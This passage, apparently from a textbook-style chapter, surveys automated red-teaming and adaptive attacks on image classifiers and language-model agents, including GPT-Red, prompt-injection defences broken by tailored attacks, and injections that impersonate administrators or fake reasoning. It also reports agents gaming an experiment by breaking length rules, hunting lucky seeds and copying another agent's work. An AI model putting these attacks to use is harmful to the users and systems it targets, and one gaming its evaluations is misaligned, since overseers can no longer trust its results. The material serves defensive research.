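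Most of the gain came from combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random. To test how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers withheld the library and left them only GCG. On a test task of forcing a model to output a random sequence of tokens, Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 (lower is better), and the best loss for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 1.06 to 6.03.

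The researchers measured loss, not the success rate of real attacks. The agents weren't quite starting from nothing, since they could still use the internet. Claude found one of the missing methods online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Claude's loss of 2.12 was better than the 3.78 of the strongest published algorithm with its default settings, but worse than that of the same algorithm after automatic tuning.

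The agents also searched for weak points in the experiment itself. Late in one run, Claude began to use longer strings than the rules allowed and to search for lucky random seeds. Its score on the development request rose sharply, but the tricks didn't help on the held-out requests. In a different run, an agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that Claude was working on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions. The researchers had to rewind that run.

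All the algorithms need the target's weights, so they don't directly threaten a model whose developer keeps the weights private. For open models, they lower the skill an attacker needs, because someone who couldn't have improved on GCG can now have an agent do it.

### A defender's own attacker

Defenders can run the same loop to find weak points before anyone else does. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI described doing this for its browser agent, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In July 2026, the company announced a much larger effort, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection, using about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

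They trained it by self-play, in which the attacking and defending models improve against each other. One round goes as follows:

1. A program picks a task, such as answering an email, and a defending model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a point where the defending model will read outside material, and gives GPT-Red control of that material and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defending model, sees what happens, revises them and submits a final attack.
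4. The program checks that the attack changes only what a real attacker could change. An attack that breaks this rule earns nothing.
5. The defending model carries on with the task and reads the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved. The defending model earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defending model must also finish the task, so it can't earn its reward by refusing to do anything. Step 4 similarly prevents the attacker from winning by rewriting parts of the system that no outsider can reach.

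In a smaller trial of the method, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defending model learned to resist a strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks included crude attempts to override previous instructions. The attacker later found a more elaborate attack, the "fake chain of thought", in which the planted text imitates a model's reasoning notes so that the model follows the attacker's plan as if it had generated the plan itself. OpenAI presented this attack as new, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another group found it independently at about the same time. This is some evidence that a defender's search can find the same weak points that outsiders would.

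OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of the difference comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could try drafts on the target. During training, GPT-Red had also often seen the probabilities behind the target's replies and a full record of the target's actions, which few real attackers get.

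The training matters most on hard targets. On ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red did about equally well on the easy ones, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded where automated search had failed.

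OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated search for universal jailbreaks alone. That is equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years, which few attackers can match.

### Carrying an attack to another model

Attackers who develop an attack on a substitute model they control don't face query limits or risk having their accounts closed. Whether the finished attack works on the target depends on how closely it is fitted to the substitute.

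Attack strings computed from one model's weights often fit that model too closely to work well on others. Wallace and colleagues list this difficulty among the drawbacks of methods like GCG. An attacker can reduce the problem by optimising a string against several models at once, which filters out strings that exploit the quirks of a single model.

Attacks in ordinary language can exploit tendencies that many models share. The fake chain of thought, for example, worked on a wide range of models. But when Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine different defending models and tried each successful attack on the other eight, many failed. The attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses, so its attacks were more varied and less likely to work on other models.

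Attackers can also practise on a good simulation of the target. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy. After practising on the copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this partly by making a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator.

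A search algorithm developed on some models can work on others, even if the strings it finds do not transfer. *Claudini* used agents to develop algorithms on three small models, where the goal was to force random tokens. The best of these algorithms then found a working attack in all 50 test cases on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after tuning. The algorithms still needed Meta-SecAlign's weights to compute each attack, but they did not have to be redesigned for it.

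An explanation of why an attack works sometimes transfers better than the attack itself. If a stored attack fails on a new model, a tester can't tell whether the weakness has gone or the wording no longer fits. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, therefore had an AI agent record why each attack should work, under what condition, and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. The agent had to record its explanation before writing the attack, so that it couldn't make one up after a lucky success. In one case, a coding agent made six routine edits to a settings file, each harmless alone, that together removed a security check. The stored explanation, that harmless edits can jointly remove a safeguard, led to a successful attack on the first attempt in a different case.

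Mao and colleagues gave each method one attack per new case, with no further search. Attacks built from the stored explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the rivals used a different model during their search. The benchmarks' own published attacks, replayed unchanged, succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the five rivals.

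### Many attacks from one weak point

A search that finds a thousand successful attacks may have found only one weak point. The search loop makes this more likely because it keeps the best candidates from each batch and generates the next batch from them. For example, once a prompt featuring a butler works, the program tries similar prompts featuring a footman, a valet and a cook.

Reinforcement learning has the same tendency. Suppose role-play succeeds 60% of the time and scrambled spelling 50%, and an attacking model uses role-play for a share q of its attempts. Its average success rate is

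0.6q + 0.5(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1. A model trained only to succeed should therefore give up scrambled spelling altogether, although half of those attacks would have worked. For an attacker, this is no loss. For a defender who wants to know where her system is weak, it hides an entire direction.

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defending model, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many models, each robust to different attacks, reduced the problem because no single strategy beat them all. Still, one of GPT-Red's developers told MIT Technology Review, in *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), that it is extremely persistent about "drilling down into an attack that it has discovered".

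An attacking model rewarded only for novelty can easily write strange messages that achieve nothing. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods usually achieved variety or effectiveness but rarely both. Their method handles the two separately. A language model first draws up a varied list of goals, and an attacking model then learns to achieve each goal, with an extra reward for attacks that differ from its previous attempts.

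*Rainbow Teaming*, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, builds variety into the selection step. The program keeps a grid of attacks in which, for example, each row is a kind of harm and each column a style of attack. It takes an attack from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and keeps the better of the new attack and the one already there. Because it compares attacks only within a cell, it keeps scrambled spelling even though role-play works more often. Later methods extend the idea to AI agents, including T-MAP, one of the five rival methods in the comparison by Mao and colleagues.

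The grid guarantees variety only across the categories its designer chose. If the bookshop's owner has columns for role-play and scrambled spelling but none for a long series of innocent questions, the search may fill every cell without ever trying such a series.

Counting explanations shows more about what a search has found than counting attacks. Mao and colleagues ran their search in 18 settings, combining two coding agents, three underlying models and three benchmarks. They grouped the 117 confirmed explanations it produced into eight families. A core of these recurred across agents, while others appeared only in particular settings. The number of families depends on how finely one sorts the explanations, but a defender who fixed only the common core would still have missed the weaknesses specific to her own system.

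## Attacks designed around a particular defence

Suppose the bookshop's owner adds a filter that blocks every message containing the word "murderer". She tests it on 500 messages that customers have used to get at the ending, and it blocks them all because each contains the word. The next customer asks "Who did it?", and the filter lets the message through because it doesn't contain "murderer".

The owner's 500 messages are a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence is tested. The customer's question is an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs or optimises against a particular defence. In the notation of the minimax formula, a static test measures the average of L(d, a) over the list, while an adaptive attacker who knows d looks for the a that maximises L(d, a). The owner can reduce the average to zero by adjusting her filter to the list, but the maximum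 may stay the same.

### Image defences that hid the gradient

Researchers learned this first with image classifiers. Standard attacks on these classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier any harder to fool, an effect researchers call gradient masking. The attack then fails in the same way as a hiker in fog who finds his way downhill by feeling the slope with his foot. If he reaches a staircase, each step is flat, so he feels no slope and stops, even though the valley is no further away.

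In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of each claimed that it withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the other partially.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, works much like the staircase, replacing each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, which leaves the attacker with no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues substituted a ramp for the staircase, but only to work out which way to change the pixels. They still ran each image through the real encoding to get the classifier's answer. Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, but the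 attack still succeeds over many steps.

The same trick works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it, for example by compressing it. If g is the clean-up and f the classifier, g(x) looks much like x. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient as if the clean-up did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Other defences use randomness. One resizes each image to a random size and adds a border of random width, so that a gradient computed for one version may be wrong for the next. Here the remedy is to average. The attacker draws n random transformations t₁ … tₙ and follows

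(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

which leads to a single change that fools the classifier under most of the random choices. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". In their own strongest test, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the attacked images correctly. Averaging brought this down to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

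Masking can also make a classifier less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on attacked images. The attack with the ramp cut that to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, so the classifier had trained only against weak attacks.

The designers' own results had contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples taken from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access had left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the problem was probably in the direct attack itself. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs, such as an attack that does no better when allowed to change the image more.

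The two defences that did not mask the gradient both relied on adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the designers' modest claims for either. The better of the two classified 47% of images correctly under attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier on unaltered images.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences and got past all of them, although almost all had been through such a test.

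The designers often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. Because they did not change it, it was a static attack against the new defence.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, and the classifier's output jumps about so much that the gradient at any one point is meaningless. The designers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues used a technique meant for randomised defences, although this one has no randomness. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

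Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each image and checking whether the classifier's scores changed more than usual. It caught 71.4% of standard attacks. Some of these attacks are detectable because they stop as soon as the classifier changes its answer, so a little noise changes it back. Others continue until the classifier is far more confident than it is about ordinary pictures. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by altering a picture of, say, a truck until the classifier gave it the same scores as an ordinary picture of a frog. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and it caught none once they also averaged over the noise.

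A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, had done no better, catching 10% of the images made by score-matching alone. Complexity was a poor guide to strength in other defences too. One very complicated defence, built from several networks with random components, sometimes misclassified ordinary images when it classified them repeatedly, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

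These findings came from a small group of researchers; Carlini, for example, worked on both studies. But Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues also caution that some of the ideas behind the defences may still be useful in another form.

### Fooling an AI agent and its detector together

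Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, applied this approach to language models. They tested eight defences on two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. In each of 100 cases, planted text tried to make the agent misuse a tool, such as by making a payment or sending out someone's health records. With no defence, the planted instructions succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, but adaptive attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents.

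Each attack added a computed string to the planted text, as in GCG, but with a goal to suit the defence. Where a detector screens outside text, the string has to fool the agent and the detector at once, so Zhan and colleagues minimised a weighted sum:

α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent begins the harmful action, L_detect is low when the detector classifies the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. One detector flagged 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted injections used against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those used against the Llama agent.

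Another defence has a model paraphrase outside text before the agent reads it, which normally scrambles a computed string. Zhan and colleagues first computed a string that made the agent obey, then a second string that made the paraphrasing model copy out the first.

Adapting to the defence does not explain the whole rise in success, because a computed string strengthens an attack even when there is no defence. A fairer comparison is between strings computed without regard to the defence and strings computed to get past it. Against paraphrasing, on the Llama agent, success rose from 8% with the non-adaptive strings to 54% with the adaptive ones. Against a filter that flags improbable-looking text, it rose from 22% to 61%. Adaptation therefore accounts for most of the success in these cases. However, the attackers had the weights of both the agent and the detector, and they faced one defence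 at a time.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences in a study that appeared in October 2025 and at USENIX Security 2026. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each one, the researchers used the attack they thought most likely to work, choosing among gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers.

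| Family | Defence | What it does | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| | RPO | Adds a computed prompt that discourages harmful replies | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
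| | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Does the same, with agents in mind | Search | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | Flags suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Flags suspicious text | Search | 94% |
| | Model Armor | Flags suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| | PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
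| | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The rates for filters come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The defences faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them.

Several attacks exploited something the defence did not cover. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in data, and the attacks that beat it looked like instructions from the system's developer. Many injections that passed the filters read like routine office policy, and a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of ordinary email.

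After an ordinary run, MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise the outside material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside material must have prompted it. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the ordinary run. Given a full description of the defence, the attacking model soon wrote injections saying that anyone summarising the text should ignore the instructions in it, which raised the success rate to 95%.

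In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The MELON result weakens that conclusion, because a language model found the flaw after reading about the defence. People still chose the search method and how to score each attempt.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, an injection can't succeed against such a defence, but the agent can do fewer kinds of task.

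### How much the defences had achieved in the first place

The gap between 1% and more than 95% for Spotlighting doesn't measure how much the attacker gained by adapting to Spotlighting. The 1% comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, where the same static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly affected even the static attack.

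The next table gives some of the results by underlying model. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished when not under attack. The query figures are the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Defence | Static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries needed | Tasks completed | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
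|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every static attack on Gemini but failed to stop most of the adaptive ones. PIGuard was the most resistant, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place, so some of its apparent resistance may come from blocking harmless inputs.

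The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have shown any difference between the defences. The search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would close most of this gap, and they report that separate runs of the search vary a lot. Still, on these figures, a simple change to the prompt gave a fairly strong model some real protection, which it did not give Gemini.

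Combining filters has not helped much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that sets of image detectors gave little more protection than single detectors against attacks designed for the whole set. Nasr and colleagues report the same for language models, where their attacks still got through several filters combined. They still favour keeping filters, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

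### A contest between people and search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for an agent, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Shorter injections scored more points, so contestants had a reason to keep looking for new ones after they had succeeded.

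The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

This comparison favours the human attackers, because it counts the combined successes of hundreds of people against a single run of the automated search. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An average skilled attacker is therefore probably no better than the search. But a deployed product faces everyone who chooses to attack it, so the contestants' combined success rate is the relevant figure for judging its security.

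Most individual submissions failed. In the scenario with Spotlighting, fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. In a scenario with MELON, the defence reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%, but some submissions still succeeded. Spotlighting appeared to make the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable, with the success rate rising from 28.8% to 43.7%. Contestants chose what to attack and how many attempts to make, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

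### Attackers who react to each reply

An attacker can adapt without knowing anything about how a defence works, by reading the replies. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this helps. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model carries out a task while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 matches. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defending model started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

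| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the matches ended.

Some of this might be due to repeated attempts alone. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, which is not far from Gemini's figure. Jain and colleagues tested this by removing the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios. The attacking model won 13 of 36 matches with its memory and none without it, given the same number of attempts. In those scenarios, at least, the attacker succeeded by learning from its failures.

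In another test on three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. A developer can't rely on the model having this history, since an attacker may be able to start a new conversation or use another account.

Jain and colleagues then replayed the inputs from 62 successful matches, unchanged, against all three models, as a static attack set would. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model that had originally lost, but only 12% of the time against the others. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 usually beat Gemini (26 times out of 36), while attacks that had beaten Gemini rarely beat GPT-5.4 (6 out of 114). A developer who tests a new model on attacks that worked on its rivals may therefore see most of them fail, and learn little about how the model would fare against an attacker who targets it directly.

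Another defence that works unevenly is an extra paragraph in the prompt telling the model to prefer its original task to later additions that contradict it. It cut the attacks' overall success rate across six scenarios from 41% to 26%. When the attacker forges a change to a reviewer's score, successes fell from 13 in 45 to none. When the attacker tries to extract a password, they stayed at 18 in 45, so an attacker who noticed the difference would target the password.

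### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse websites. An innocent-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired, led the agent to a false sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. The screen did not show where the pop-up led. The attacking model had information about how each defence worked but no access to its weights, and it could try at most ten versions of each page.

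The adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and links. That average is weak evidence that adaptation helped, because fixed pages, which the attacker had not adapted, already succeeded 92% of the time against the first type of agent and 89% against the second when there was no defence, and most of the defences did not lower those rates. Being new to the defences was enough for the fixed pages to get past most of them, although several of the same defences had stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups, which stated their harmful purpose openly.

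Adapting the attack makes a visible difference only where the defence worked to begin with. With SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots, the fixed pages succeeded 24% of the time against the screenshot-only agent and 16% against the other agent. Adaptation raised these rates to 78% and 81%. With a defence that puts examples of cautious behaviour in the prompt, the success rate against the screenshot-only agent rose from 37% to 70%.

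Zhang and colleagues also tried to adapt a defence to the attack. When they retrained a detector on their fixed pages, it stopped all of them. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. They did not report any new adaptive attacks against the retrained detector.

### Whether real attackers have the same advantages

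A developer could fairly object that these tests give the attacker too many advantages. Nasr and colleagues put no firm limit on computing power. When they attacked the filters, they gave the search each filter's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding. A product can hide that score from users and close an account after the twentieth suspicious message. Zhang and colleagues likewise gave the attacker SnapGuard's measurements after every attempt, and Zhan and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to everything.

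Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether the defences work, and that how much effort it takes to break them is a separate question. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, provided that no one could carry out that much. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

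A successful attack designed around a defence is good evidence against a designer's claim that the defence is robust. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to install the defence, because real attackers may never attempt an attack that takes more resources than it is worth. The company needs to know how many resources the attack used.

The attacks often used very little computation. The median search against Gemini needed between 14 and 46 queries with the defences in the second table above, and the median never exceeded 110 for any defence on any model. Anyone with an ordinary account could send that many messages. The objection about computation applies more to the reinforcement learning attacks, which took repeated training and used the probabilities behind the target's replies. Those attacks produced the results for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

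Withholding the filter's score probably slows attackers down, but the contest suggests that it doesn't stop them. Contestants never saw a confidence score, yet they produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting. They did see the agent's reasoning and actions, which someone who plants text on a web page normally can't. But that attacker can often open an account, run their own copy of the agent on the page, and refine the text until it works. The victim's account may show nothing suspicious until the finished attack arrives, and the replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that an attack refined on the same model will usually work again.

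A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can reach many agents. Suppose an injection works on one agent in 200, about the rate at which submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. If 10,000 agents read the page, 50 of them follow the planted instructions. An attacker who wants one particular person's email needs a much higher success rate, so a defence that cuts the rate from 11% to 0.4% is a serious obstacle unless the attacker can practise first.

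## How defences trained on known attacks do against unforeseen ones

The two image defences whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not disprove both relied on adversarial training, which makes a classifier practise on attacks. The trainer has to choose which attacks. She picks a set S of changes that an attacker might make to an image, and looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

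Here f_θ is the classifier, x is an image with correct label y, and ℓ measures the error. For each training image, an attack algorithm searches S for the change δ that raises the error most. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the average error on the altered images, and the attack algorithm runs again on the adjusted classifier.

Everything the trainer knows about the attacker goes into S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. A common choice is the L∞ ball, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to some ε, such as 8/255 of the full brightness range. Another is the L2 ball, which limits the overall size of the change, √(Σδᵢ²), so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot if he leaves the others alone. Slightly warping an image can change the pixels along sharp edges by more than either ball allows, so a classifier can do perfectly on the training objective without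 ever having trained on a warped image.

The same applies to text if S contains rewordings of a request instead of changes to pixels. When the bookshop's owner trained her chatbot on role-play, S was the set of rewordings that used role-play.

### Eight attacks held out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures how far protection extends beyond the attacks a defence was trained on. Defenders may not train on the test attacks. In a later revision, the benchmark has eight main attacks. Snow adds snowflakes, Wood overlays rings like those of a tree, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons and Elastic warps the picture. The other four imitate coarse pixels, compression errors, colour glitches and patterned noise. Each attack uses the classifier's gradient to cause as much error as possible,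 for instance by adjusting the brightness of every snowflake.

The table gives the share of images that five classifiers labelled correctly. The L∞ attack in the third column could change each pixel by up to 4/255.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | L∞ attack | Average over the eight held-out attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
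| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ attacks | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |

Training on known attacks gives some protection against unforeseen ones. Training a ResNet-50 on L∞ attacks raised its accuracy against them by 38.9 percentage points, and its average accuracy against the held-out attacks by 8.4. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers set the strength of each attack separately and the held-out ones may be stronger. The average also overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose among the eight held-out attacks, because that attacker will use Kaleidoscope, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.7%.

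Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger starting point, since it did better on average against the held-out attacks. For the two ResNet-50s in the table, that advantage comes entirely from the compression attack, against which L2 training gave 39.7% and L∞ training 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, L2 training averaged 10.2% and L∞ training 10.4%.

ConvNeXt-V2, a larger and more modern network, had no adversarial training and failed on every image under the L∞ attack, yet it beat both adversarially trained ResNets in average accuracy against the held-out attacks. A classifier's score on the usual L∞ test is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against other attacks, and general improvements in training can help against unforeseen ones. More varied training images also help. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, adding an image-mixing method called PixMix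 to L∞ training raised accuracy on the equivalent held-out attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, and on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### When robustness to one attack costs robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, that an obvious remedy, training on more kinds of attack, can fail even in a very simple setting. A version of their argument follows.

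Each example has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise shifted slightly, by η, towards the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but all of them together predict it almost perfectly.

Suppose Alice may change each feature by up to 2η. She can reverse the lean of all the weak features but can barely move the strong one. Bob may change the features by a total of 2, divided as he likes. He can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but his total is far too small to reverse the lean of thousands of weak ones.

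Now a classifier receives an example whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features lean to −1. It may be a +1 example that Alice has altered, or a −1 example that Bob has altered. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so no classifier can tell them apart, and whatever it gains on one it loses on the other:

accuracy against Alice + accuracy against Bob ≤ 100%

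A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 90% accuracy against Alice and 10% against Bob. One that uses only the weak features gets almost 0% against Alice and almost 100% against Bob. More data or a larger network can't help, because the limit comes from the examples.

The trade-off isn't necessarily this severe for real images, and classifiers can learn to withstand several attacks to a useful degree. But the argument shows why protecting against one attack direction may weaken protection against another. For example, after extra safety training, the small language model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested became more resistant to reworded requests but less resistant to computed strings.

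### What theory can promise about an unknown attacker

A guarantee against an unforeseen attack has to replace the missing knowledge of S with something else. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, replace it with an assumption about the network. The defender trains on a set of changes S, and the attacker uses a larger set T, which includes S. The classifier has two parts: h, which turns an image into a list of features, and g, which turns the features into a label. Their measure of how far an attacker can move the features is the variation

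V(h, T) = E max_{x₁,x₂∈T(x)} ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂

where T(x) contains every version of image x that the attacker can produce. If L_S and L_T are the expected losses under the worst attack from each set, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast g's output can change as the features change, and ρ does the same for the loss as the output changes.

The worst version of an image in S and the worst in T both belong to T, so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. The rest of the classifier can turn that distance into a difference in loss at most ρσ times as large.

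The defender can't calculate V(h, T), the variation of the features h under the unforeseen attacks T, because she doesn't know T. The paper therefore assumes that an "expansion function" exists, which bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over S, the attacks she knows. If it exists, she can protect herself against T by keeping the features steady under S. Nobody can check this assumption for an unforeseen attack, and it would fail for one that changes features S never disturbed.

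Training classifiers on changes that are small by an estimate of human perception has modestly improved their accuracy against unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on a 100-class version of their benchmark. The best classifier trained on L∞ or L2 attacks was 22.6% accurate on the held-out attacks. A classifier trained on perceptually small changes reached 26.2%, and adding a penalty on variation raised this to 29.5%.

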